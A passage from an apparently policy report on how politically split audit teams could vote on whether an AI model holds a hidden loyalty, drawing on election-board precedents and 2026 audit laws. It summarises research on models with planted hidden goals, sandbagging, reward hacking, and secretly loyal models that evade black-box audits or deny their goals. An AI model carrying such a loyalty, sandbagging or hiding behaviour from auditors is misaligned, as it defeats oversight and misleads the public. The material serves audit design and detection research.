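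The Republican Party did not renominate Van Langevelde when his term ended in January 2021. Idaho's courts had stopped party leaders from removing two redistricting commissioners who had compromised, but nothing in Michigan prevented a party from replacing a canvasser at the end of a term.

### Ordering the canvassers to act

In August 2022 the state board tied on two proposals, the abortion-rights amendment and Promote the Vote, which proposed expanding early voting and changing how canvassers certify elections. Opponents of Promote the Vote said its petition had not listed every part of the constitution it would affect. State election staff had found enough valid signatures for both proposals, but the board's two Republicans voted against them.

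The campaigns asked the Michigan Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring an official to perform a legal duty. A court can issue one only if the official has a clear duty to act and the person asking has a clear right to the action and no other adequate remedy. The act must also be "ministerial", meaning the law defines it so precisely that it leaves no room for judgement.

The court voted five to two to order the board to certify both proposals. The majority reasoned that the board's job was to check the petitions' form and signatures, and that the abortion petition contained all the right words in the right order, regardless of the spacing. The dissenters thought the missing spaces made the text harder to read and raised a real question about whether it met the law's requirements. The next day, all four canvassers voted to certify the proposals, just in time to finalise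 the ballot.

The court has also ruled against Democratic canvassers. In 2021 they blocked a Republican-backed petition to repeal a law on the governor's emergency powers. That June the court, which had a majority of Democratic nominees, ordered the board to certify the petition.

Even a mechanical question can be hard to settle. In 2012 the board tied on whether a petition's heading was in large enough type. The court did not order the proposal onto the ballot until August, more than three months after the vote, and it split 4–3.

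In May 2022 a tie stood because the canvassers' duty was less clear. Election staff had found thousands of forged signatures on the petitions of Republican candidates for governor and recommended disqualifying five of the candidates. The board split 2–2, which kept the five off the ballot. One of them, Perry Johnson, argued that officials should have checked every disputed signature against voter records. The courts refused to intervene because he had not shown that the canvassers had a clear legal duty to do so.

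Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would mostly be exercising judgement. If the law clearly required it, a court could order them to hand over their test results or file a report by a certain date, but it could not use the same procedure to tell them how to interpret the results.

### Certification as a constitutional duty

In November 2022, 60% of voters approved Promote the Vote, one of the two proposals the tie had nearly kept off the ballot. The measure made certifying election results a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" of each canvasser. County boards must rely only on the returns from their precincts, and the state board only on the counties' certified results.

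Some canvassers have resisted since then. In May 2024 two Republicans in Delta County refused to certify a recall election in which voters had removed three county commissioners. State officials warned them they were breaking the law, and the board certified the results within days. That summer a Republican canvasser in Kalamazoo County suggested he might not certify the presidential election. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan sued him, and he promised in writing to certify it.

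These disputes ended quickly because the amendment left the canvassers little to argue about. A canvasser who refuses can still cause delay, but officials or voters who object have a much easier case in court. The duty covers election results but not ballot petitions, so the state board could still tie on a petition, as it did in August 2022.

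## What a split audit team would have to decide about an AI model

Unlike Michigan's canvassers, auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would have to use judgement. Under the definition, they would have to decide whether the model treats one actor differently from comparable ones, whether the difference serves that actor's interests, whether someone caused it on purpose, and whether they kept it secret. Auditors who agree on the first question can still disagree on the other three.

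Researchers have put hidden goals into AI models and asked auditors to find them. The results suggest how strong the evidence would be when a split team voted.

### The evidence in front of the auditors

| Evidence | What it could show | What a sceptical auditor could reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about the suspected principal and about comparable people | Whether the model favours the principal | The training data described these people differently, or the comparison was unfair |
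| Readings of the model's internal activity | Whether the model holds information that it does not state | The information may be there without affecting what the model does |
| Training data | Whether someone added material that promotes the principal | Ordinary text also praises powerful people |
| Company records and interviews | Who changed the model, and why | The changes had an innocent purpose |

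An audit team can see an AI model's answers, but the developer controls access to everything else. The team might therefore have to vote on whether to demand more access before it could vote on what the evidence means, and a faction that expects unfavorable findings has the most to gain from blocking the demand.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide covert tampering with a model's behaviour into three kinds: a general political bias, a backdoor that a trigger phrase switches on, and a loyalty that needs no trigger. They worry least about political bias, because ordinary testing detects it fairly easily. A team split along party lines could find it the hardest of the three to agree on. Both factions would see that the model describes one party more warmly, but they would disagree about whether that party deserves it.

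A secretly loyal model might also give auditors no evidence of its loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay, argues that the best strategy for a capable model would be to behave well for a long time and act only when it could secure its principal's position. Even honest auditors would then have to vote on transcripts that showed nothing wrong.

### Experiments with hidden goals

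*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game found the model's objective, a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. The teams had different levels of access. According to a summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

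A score of three out of four is encouraging, but the game had no harmless models, so it could not show how often auditors wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some in a test of whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. One group at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

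The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. The evidence was contradictory throughout. Readings of the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the innocent models' odd habits produced the same signal.

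Those auditors were colleagues who all wanted the right answer. A partisan team would have evidence of the same quality, and any member could find support in it for the conclusion they preferred.

Loyalties seem even harder to find from the outside. Lamerton and Roger tested models that secretly favoured a particular politician. Five standard black-box methods detected nothing until the auditors knew the politician's name, and after that no method succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. They also gave an automated auditor both the name and the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared, but the ordinary version of the smallest model still looked loyal in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the secretly loyal version. Each figure comes from only 20 audits, but an auditor who wanted to dismiss a finding could fairly cite these figures.

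#### Looking inside the model

White-box access helps, though less reliably than the 2025 game might suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They gave an AI agent different auditing tools and counted how often it identified the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, a black-box one that gives the model many different openings and collects what it writes.

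White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models. On the models that best resisted questioning, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Sometimes the tool worked but the agent misread the result. In one case, the hidden behaviour was enthusiasm that grew as a conversation went on. Summaries of the model's conversations plainly described this, but agents took it for flattery.

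A more promising result came from the research group FAR.AI in October 2026. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. The researchers trained the probes on about 160,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the speaker had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on eight models that had hidden goals and denied having them.

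The test was well suited to the auditors' problem. A model would either falsely or truthfully deny having a goal, and because the wording could be identical, nobody could tell the two apart by reading the transcript. On five of the eight models, a probe given one false and one honest denial picked out the false one between 90% and 99.7% of the time. On two others the figure was a little over 80%, and on the last it was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

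One of the eight models had something close to a hidden loyalty to a company. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, it steered questions about computing hardware towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense has no hidden goal in that setting, so its denial does not register as false.

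Two auditors could therefore use the same probe on the same model and get opposite readings, both accurate. An auditor could get a clean result, deliberately or by accident, just by testing the model in the wrong setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues say this problem holds back the use of probes in audits before a model's release.

Experts also disagree about how far to trust such tests. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had tried probes on most of the same models four months earlier and found them ineffective. The October result is better evidence that probes can work, because it used far more varied training examples. But Cooney and colleagues also raise a more basic worry, that models built for these experiments may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The October paper gives the same explanation for its 63%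 result, and reports that the score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Researchers can investigate a surprising score like this because they know what they put into the model, which auditors of a commercial model would not know.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results from auditing games vary with how researchers produced the test models, and that nobody knows whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Any internal reading is also open to an objection explained in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods: a probe can show that a model contains some information but not that the model uses it. Such a result is enough to raise an alarm but is weak support for a public accusation, because a model can contain a great deal of information about a politician without acting on their behalf.

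### Grok and Elon Musk's views

A divided team would have found the Grok 4 case of July 2025 easier to describe than to judge. Grok displayed its searches, so users could see it look up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* refers to the episode without naming the model and calls the consultation systematic.

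xAI's explanation was that the model knew who had made it and went looking for what the company or its owner had said. The company then changed the model's instructions.

A divided team would have agreed on the first of the four questions, whether the model treated one person differently. The second is less clear, because a model can look up a man's views without adopting them, though one that regularly adopted them would spread them to a large audience. The fourth is awkward for both sides. Anyone who looked could see the searches, which is evidence against a hidden loyalty, but xAI had not announced the behaviour before users found it.

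The auditors would have disagreed mainly about intent. Those friendly to Musk could accept xAI's account, which is plausible and requires no conspiracy. Those hostile to him could answer that a company has little reason to look hard for a flaw that flatters its owner. The model's answers cannot show which side is right.

Auditors might have narrowed the gap by telling the model that a different company had built it and asking the same questions. If it then looked up the head of that company instead, xAI's explanation would gain a good deal of support. If it still looked up Musk, the explanation would look weaker, though the training data might still be the cause. To go further, auditors would need the instructions that staff gave during training and their messages about them, and a faction satisfied with xAI's explanation could vote against asking for either.

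The case also shows that it can be hard to know in advance which faction will protect whom. Musk was one of Donald Trump's largest supporters in the 2024 election, but by July 2025 the two had fallen out in public. A team chosen in January 2025 to balance Musk's friends and critics might have had few friends of his left by the summer.

### Whom the loyalty serves

#### A principal allied with one faction

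A partisan split is most likely when the principal belongs to one of the factions or funds it. Auditors from that faction would lose an ally by reporting, and perhaps their own positions, as Aaron Van Langevelde lost his in Michigan after voting to certify the 2020 election. Auditors from the other faction would gain from a scandal. Each side would have reason to suspect the other's votes, even if everyone voted honestly.

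Members of both the FEC and the House Ethics Committee have sometimes voted against their own side, so an audit team would not automatically split. An auditor from A who votes against a report also takes a risk, because a later discovery would make the vote look like a cover-up. That risk is greater when the evidence is strong and likely to come out. It would do much less to discourage such a vote when the evidence is a slight difference in tone across several hundred answers.

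#### A principal allied with neither

Even if both factions wanted to expose a foreign government, they could disagree for nonpartisan reasons about how much proof to require. FEC commissioners similarly disagree about what evidence justifies an investigation.

Two auditors who both think there is a 70% chance that a model is loyal to a hostile state can still vote differently on whether to report it. Reporting makes sense for an auditor when the chance *p* that the loyalty is real exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a false accusation and *M* is the harm of missing a real loyalty. An auditor who considers the two harms equal has a threshold of 50% and votes to report. One who considers a false accusation nine times worse, perhaps because the government would have to stop using a model it depends on, has a threshold of 90% and votes against.

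Taylor and colleagues set such standards in advance. To win their game, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each innocent model was. They also had to present evidence that a referee scored at least four out of seven for clarity. A confidence of 70% would have failed whether the model was sandbagging or innocent. A team without an agreed standard would choose one after it knew who stood to be accused.

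Some foreign influence would be fairly easy to prove. Some Chinese developers' models repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive political questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, by the same pairwise measure, their probes could tell false answers from truthful ones at least 98% of the time on all but the smallest of these models. But an American AI model labeled which answers were false, so the test relied on somebody's view of the facts.

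A foreign principal can also become a partisan issue. One behaviour in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues was a preference for Russian interests. If one faction wanted better relations with Moscow, its auditors might consider the model's pro-Russian answers a respectable foreign policy position, and the team would be back in the first situation.

#### The developer as principal

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and governments as its top suspects. Senior staff at AI companies have direct access to training systems and may be able to get around the monitoring that constrains others.

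Party lines don't reliably predict how a team would vote in this case. If the chief executive funds one faction, the team would probably vote as it would on any other ally of that faction. Equal seats help little if both factions depend on the company for money, jobs or government systems.

Promoting the developer can be innocent too. A company's model may recommend the company's own products because its published instructions tell it to. Less obvious favouritism is hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues tested models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and none of the white-box tools helped. A black-box method that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did help. It produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in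 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### What a rival might suspect

One clear advantage of drawing auditors from opposing factions is that political rivals already have names to test. Lamerton and Roger's black-box methods found nothing until the auditors had a name. Faction B's auditors would want to test whether the model favours A's leader and his main donors, and A's would want to test the same for B's. A neutral team might be slow to suggest either test for fear of looking partisan.

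*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty has to serve somebody in particular, which gives investigators somewhere to start. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people deserve priority as possible principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone at the leading companies with access to the training systems. The shorter list is small enough that auditors could test the model for loyalty to each person on it.

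A proper test of one name also tests others for comparison. Lamerton and Roger did this with their mid-sized model, using prompts that already contained the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. They detected loyalty to the real principal 18% of the time and to four other politicians between 4% and 8% of the time. A gap like that would help a divided team answer the objection that the model says such things about everybody. Models from other companies could be a further check. A loyalty planted at one developer probably would not appear in the others' models, but companies train on much of the same text, and a bias that all their models share would look normal.

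The harder part is guessing when the loyalty appears. Lamerton and Roger point out that a full search would have to test every plausible principal in every plausible circumstance, which they consider too expensive. With 25 names, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, a team would need 50,000 conversations, not counting controls. A government could probably afford that, but few auditors working to a deadline would do it for every release. A rival's suspicions would shorten the list but leave gaps, since neither faction has a reason to suggest a donor to both.

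### A voting calculation

Suppose a team of six auditors, three from each faction, examines a model with a real loyalty that favours faction A. The auditors vote independently, and each of B's votes to report the loyalty with probability 0.9, while each of A's does so with probability 0.5. These probabilities are invented to show how the results change when the voting rule or the auditors change.

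Under a rule that requires four votes, a report can pass in three ways:

- All three of B's auditors vote yes (probability 0.729) and at least one of A's does (0.875).
- Two of B's vote yes (0.243) and at least two of A's do (0.5).
- One of B's votes yes (0.027) and all three of A's do (0.125).

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 0.76, so the team reports the loyalty 76% of the time. If A's auditors are more reluctant and vote yes with probability 0.1, the figure falls to 20%, although the evidence and B's willingness to vote yes have not changed.

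If only three votes are required, B's auditors can report a hidden loyalty without any votes from A's. In the second case, the team would then report the loyalty 80% of the time. But the three-vote rule also produces more false reports. Suppose the model has no hidden loyalty, and each of B's auditors would wrongly vote to report one with probability 0.3 and each of A's with probability 0.02. The four-vote rule would produce a false report 0.2% of the time, and the three-vote rule 3.9% of the time.

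The choice of rule also affects what outsiders can learn from an audit. Suppose that one audited model in ten has a loyalty that favours A, and that A's auditors are the reluctant kind. Under the four-vote rule, a report would be right about 93% of the time. But if the team reported nothing, the chance that the model had a loyalty would fall only from 10% to about 8%, which is little reassurance. Under the three-vote rule, a report would be right about 70% of the time, and if the team reported nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%.

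#### Several votes in a row

An audit could require separate votes to ask for white-box access, record a suspicion and tell an authority. If each motion needs four votes and independently has a 76% chance of passing, all three pass only 44% of the time. With the more reluctant auditors, all three pass less than 1% of the time.

That assumes the auditors decide afresh at each stage. If every auditor voted the same way each time, a loyalty that passed the first vote would pass the others, and the figure would stay at 76%. Real teams would probably fall somewhere in between. An auditor who doubted the first set of transcripts might also change their mind after seeing the model's internals. But new evidence did not break the tie in the FEC's case against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity.

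#### Voting in blocs

The least realistic assumption is that auditors vote independently. FEC commissioners from the same party have usually voted together. If each faction's three auditors agree beforehand to vote together, the probabilities above apply to each faction instead of to each auditor.

| | Four votes needed, independent | Four votes needed, blocs | Three votes needed, independent | Three votes needed, blocs |
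|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real loyalty, A's probability 0.5 | 76% | 45% | 96% | 95% |
| Real loyalty, A's probability 0.1 | 20% | 9% | 80% | 91% |
| No loyalty | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 31% |

The four-vote rule gives each bloc a veto. B's bloc cannot pass anything without A, so the chance of a report is now 0.9 times the chance that A agrees.

Bloc voting damages the three-vote rule even more, because one faction's mistake is enough to produce a false report, whereas at least three independent auditors would have to make the same mistake. Under bloc voting, a model with no loyalty gets a false report 31% of the time. If one model in ten had a loyalty, about three-quarters of the reports would be wrong.

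Auditors on both sides would also read the same transcripts and probe results, so their errors would tend to coincide even if they never met. The independent columns therefore probably understate how often any real team would make false reports.

Stronger evidence would do more than either rule. If it convinced A's auditors to vote yes with probability 0.9 too, and everyone voted independently, the team would report the loyalty 98% of the time under the four-vote rule. The experiments described above suggest that auditors today would rarely have evidence that clear about a narrow loyalty.

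A single independent member can more than double the chance of a report. Suppose that two of A's auditors vote yes with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.5. Under the four-vote rule, the chance of a report rises from 20% to 46%, because when all three of B's auditors agree, one vote from the other side is enough. Dara Lindenbaum was in this position at the FEC, and Van Langevelde was in Michigan. A faction that could choose its own auditors could keep people like them off the next team.

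## Reporting rules for AI auditors who disagree

An auditor's vote has an effect only if a rule gives it one, for example by requiring a report to a regulator or by making a developer wait for approval. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers adopted or proposed several such rules for AI audits in 2026. None appears to require partisan balance or to determine what happens when auditors disagree.

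### Who hires the auditors and who reads their findings

Illinois passed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue in the previous year was above $500 million. The auditor's only financial interest in the developer may be its fee, which cannot depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

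The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each failure, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the audit as relatively modest because it evaluates whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not the model itself. Unless the framework promised to prevent hidden loyalties, the auditor would have no obvious reason to look for them.

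The developer also handles the report before the state does, and may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends the redacted version to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency (DLA Piper, 2026). It must also publish that version and describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. If the company's chief executive were the principal, his own employees would decide how much of the evidence the state could read.

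California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire a designated auditor before releasing a model. Each designated auditor sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but the report need not include its findings about any model.

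The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. This is a kind of balance between rivals, but the rivals are commercial and only advise on standards.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up an AI standards and safety commission with a membership fixed by law, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators could have reserved seats on it for each party. An even earlier version would have given a developer an advantage in court if an approved body had certified its model. Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the final text, an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit, so a developer loses little if its auditors cannot agree on approval.

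The other California law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must be on it. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the audited company a signed report that lists anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access. A team would therefore have to disclose that it could not get white-box access, but not that its members drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. AB 1405 does not require the auditor to send the report to the state.

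An auditor who disagreed with colleagues would get only limited help from the law's whistleblower protection. An audit firm may not stop its employees from telling state officials that the firm has broken the audit rules, which include a duty to use impartial judgement. But an employee who thought the others had misread the evidence might not qualify, and the protection covers reports of misconduct by the audit firm, not by the company it audits.

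AB 1405 could also make it harder to put partisans on an audit team, because it bars auditors with any "interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for auditors free from commercial or political influence. Drawing a team from rival factions instead assumes that auditors will have political loyalties and that the best remedy is to balance them. California's rules don't settle whether a party's nominee could lawfully take part.

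#### Federal proposals and voluntary pledges

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would hire auditors licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The auditors would report to the director twice a year and after any extra audit the director requested. They could refer violations to the US attorney general or state attorneys general, and would have to if there were an imminent catastrophic risk.

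The two sponsors wrote that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties". Their draft does not appear to apply that idea to the auditors. It does offer a way around a conflict of interest in Washington. Both parties hold state attorney general posts, so evidence that a model was loyal to the president would not have to go only to his own appointees. But a split audit team might never agree to refer the evidence. If Congress passed the draft, it could also override the Illinois law for three years.

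In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The reported terms cover who will check the companies but not what happens if those people disagree.

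Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast a small group of evaluators embedded in the company, who have a lot of access but less independence, with a larger body of outside auditors, who have more independence but less access. They also describe the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Limits like these can determine an audit's findings before the auditors vote.

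The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an evaluator that would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. It would test both the models that government departments use and the commercial ones that most offices rely on. The proposal has no rule for disagreement or party balance. If Congress placed the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, ties would not arise at the top because a single comptroller general runs that agency, but final decisions would depend on one person. Congress could add some balance by sending each report to the leaders of both parties at the same time. Otherwise, a majority from the president's party might read a finding about him before the minority does.

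Forethought recommends building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and having several independent groups test each model. If two evaluators disagreed, each could publish its own conclusion, whereas a single team split in half might publish nothing.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who gets the findings | What happens if the auditors reach no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
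| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The law requires an answer on compliance, but has no known rule for a split team |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The law does not require anyone to receive them | The developer can release the model anyway |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the audited company | The audited company | Auditors must list gaps in their evidence, but not disagreements |
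| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from licensed organisations | The director of CAISI | The director can ask for another audit |
| Evaluator for Congress | Congress would set up the evaluator | Congress, and the public where possible | The proposal leaves this open |

### One tied vote, two questions

Suppose three auditors from faction A and three from faction B examine a model that a government department wants to buy. B's auditors believe the model secretly favours A's leader, and A's auditors don't. Any motion needs four votes to pass.

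| Question put to the team | Result of a 3–3 vote | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Report a loyalty? | The motion fails, so there is no report | The department buys it, and outsiders assume the audit was clean |
| Clear the model? | The motion fails, so there is no clearance | The department cannot buy it until the team agrees or someone else decides |

The evidence and the auditors' opinions are the same in both rows. The wording of the question determines which faction has to find a fourth vote, which affects how each behaves before the vote. If the question is whether to report a loyalty, A's auditors can get what they want by doing nothing, so they have reason to refuse white-box tests. If the question is whether to clear the model, they need to persuade someone from B, and a white-box test that supports their view would help.

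If every auditor votes, and does so consistently, a four-vote clearance rule withholds approval in exactly the cases where three votes would be enough to issue a report, because a model that falls short of four votes for clearance has at least three auditors against it. The two rules therefore catch the same loyalties and make the same mistakes, but a mistaken refusal to clear a model delays a sale, while a mistaken report publicly accuses somebody.

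A team could also require four votes for either conclusion and record a tie as "unresolved". To illustrate what this would add, the results below use the invented probabilities from the earlier voting calculation, with the more reluctant auditors from A, and assume that each auditor votes independently.

| | Reported | Unresolved | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model loyal to A's leader | 20% | 59% | 20% |
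| Model with no hidden loyalty | 0.2% | 3.7% | 96% |

If one model in ten had such a loyalty, a model with an unresolved result would have about a 64% chance of having one, and a cleared model about a 2% chance. If the team announced only its reports, outsiders could not tell these two groups apart and would be left with the earlier figure of about 8% for both. Publishing the tie would therefore give outsiders useful information even though the auditors had not agreed.

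Partisan voting would remove much of that value. If each faction's auditors always voted together, B's mistaken suspicions would cause many more ties, and the chance of a loyalty after an unresolved result would be only about 23%. Ties should also be announced automatically. If announcing a tie took four votes, the auditors who had blocked the report could also block the announcement, as members of the House Ethics Committee can.

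Clearance matters only if someone requires it, and California's SB 813 expressly avoids making an audit a condition of release. Government purchasing is a more likely place to start, because a department doesn't need a new licensing system to refuse to buy an uncleared model. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement. If clearance had a deadline, a faction that wanted it could also defeat the rule by waiting for the automatic approval that Beier and MacCarthy propose.

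#### What a clearance should state

No current test can show that a model has no hidden loyalty. Auditors can more accurately report that they found none, but this is of little use unless readers know which possible principals they tested, in what circumstances, and with how much access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They also recommend that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, so a clearance might need to lapse after the developer retrains the model.

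Separate votes on the facts and on their interpretation would also help. All six auditors might agree that the model gave A's leader warmer summaries than it gave comparable politicians in 300 of 400 trials, yet split 3–3 on whether someone had deliberately caused the difference. A single motion covering both questions would fail and hide the agreement, as votes on whole plans did in New York's redistricting commission.

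### Designs for a team that might tie

The following designs assume a team of six, three from each faction. Most of them can work together.

| Design | How it works | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes to report | The team cannot announce a loyalty without a vote from each faction | The FEC's enforcement votes | One faction can keep a real loyalty secret |
| Four votes to clear | A tie withholds approval | Michigan's canvassers, whose 2–2 vote in 2022 kept five candidates off the ballot | One faction can block a harmless model |
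| Separate signed reports | Each faction publishes its own conclusions | The two plans from New York's redistricting commission | Readers may believe only their own side |
| One faction can open an inquiry | Three votes start an investigation, but four are needed to conclude it | The Office of Congressional Conduct, where three votes can continue a review | A faction can keep investigating its rivals' allies |
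| Staff findings after a fixed time | Nonpartisan staff's report becomes public unless four auditors vote to delay it once | The House rule on referrals from its outside ethics office | Accusations become public before anyone has judged them |
| Neutral tie-breaker | A seventh person votes when the others split 3–3 | New Jersey's redistricting commissions | The factions fight over who gets the job |
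| Protection against empty seats | A court fills a seat if a faction does not | Idaho's redistricting commission | The faction may disown the court's choice |

#### Opening an inquiry and publishing the findings

Letting one faction open an inquiry matters most for white-box access, because the faction that feared the result could no longer block the request. Illinois requires developers to give auditors access to what they reasonably need, but a split team would still have to decide what it needed. A rule could let any three auditors make the request if they gave a written reason and named the suspicion the material would test. A limit on requests would discourage one side from trying to exhaust a company with them.

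The publication rule needs a starting date that no faction controls, such as the day the auditors first get access to the model. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral deadline lacks such a date. The staff also need some protection from the factions, because if hiring them took four votes, either side could block it and leave nobody to write a report.

Separate reports would be more useful with a shared appendix, signed by both factions, that lists the tests they ran and the results. Each faction could then explain in its own report what it thinks the results mean. An audit team's dissent could be as narrow as the minority report that two of Idaho's redistricting commissioners wrote in 2021. Courts should not treat the dissent as the whole team's position, the way they treat a statement by blocking commissioners as the FEC's.

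#### Choosing the tie-breaker and filling the seats

Audit teams should choose a tie-breaker before anyone knows which model they will audit, because neither faction can then tell which side will have an ally to protect. A lottery among qualified people, like the one California uses in redistricting, would make it harder for either side to pick a friend. The tie-breaker should also have to give full reasons with the vote, rather than afterwards, as happened in New Jersey.

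Empty seats cause different problems depending on the quorum. If four auditors must be present, a faction can stop an audit by withdrawing its members, and if three are enough, the faction that stays has complete control. A court can prevent both outcomes by filling the seats quickly. The team would also need a rule against removing auditors without good cause, like the one that protects Arizona's redistricting commissioners.

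Embedded evaluators are also vulnerable because the developer can end their access. A rule that handles vacancies fairly between factions doesn't help if the company shuts out the whole team. In a government purchase, lost access should count as a refusal of clearance.

### Objections to the designs

#### False accusations

The four-vote rule for reports gives the most protection against false accusations, since a mistaken or malicious faction cannot speak for the team. Separate reports and automatic publication prevent silence, but they weaken this protection by letting weak accusations reach the public, as happened with one of the allegations against the congressman Mike Collins. The damage from a false accusation in an AI audit would extend beyond the developer, since voters might conclude that a politician had corrupted a model he knew nothing about.

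Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a formal chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. An audit for hidden loyalties should also give this chance to the suspected principal, who may not work for the company. The auditors should publish the reply with the report. But a correction period also warns a guilty principal, so the auditors would need to save copies of the model and training records first.

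The public might assume that every model reported as "unresolved" has a hidden loyalty, although under the assumptions above more than a third would have none. Publishing a number alongside the word could help, but the auditors would have to agree on it.

#### Leaked trade secrets

AI companies already resist outside access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries can help an outsider copy a model or extract some of its training data. Auditors from political factions add another risk because people outside the team may press them for material to use against an opponent.

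Brundage and colleagues suggest reducing the exposure by letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In a split team, that smaller group would need at least one person from each faction, or one side would have to take the other's word for what the records contained.

Auditors may not always need complete access either. Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers to spot lies by four language models, varying how much of each model's internal activity the classifiers could use. The first step beyond the text and word probabilities was crucial, while deeper access mattered less. More queries and larger classifiers helped modestly. This suggests that a developer could allow a useful test by sharing only a small part of a model's internal activity. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested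 for lies in general, not hidden loyalties. A different task in the same paper, catching a developer that substituted one response for another, needed much more internal access.

None of the voting designs prevents a leak, and automatic publication would make one worse if nobody had removed the secrets first. The developer should not redact the report alone, for the reason the Illinois law illustrates. One alternative is for the developer to propose redactions, a neutral official to rule on them, and one recipient from each party to get the full version. California's SB 813 has a useful provision, although it covers auditors' reports about themselves. A designated auditor that redacts something must keep the original for five years.

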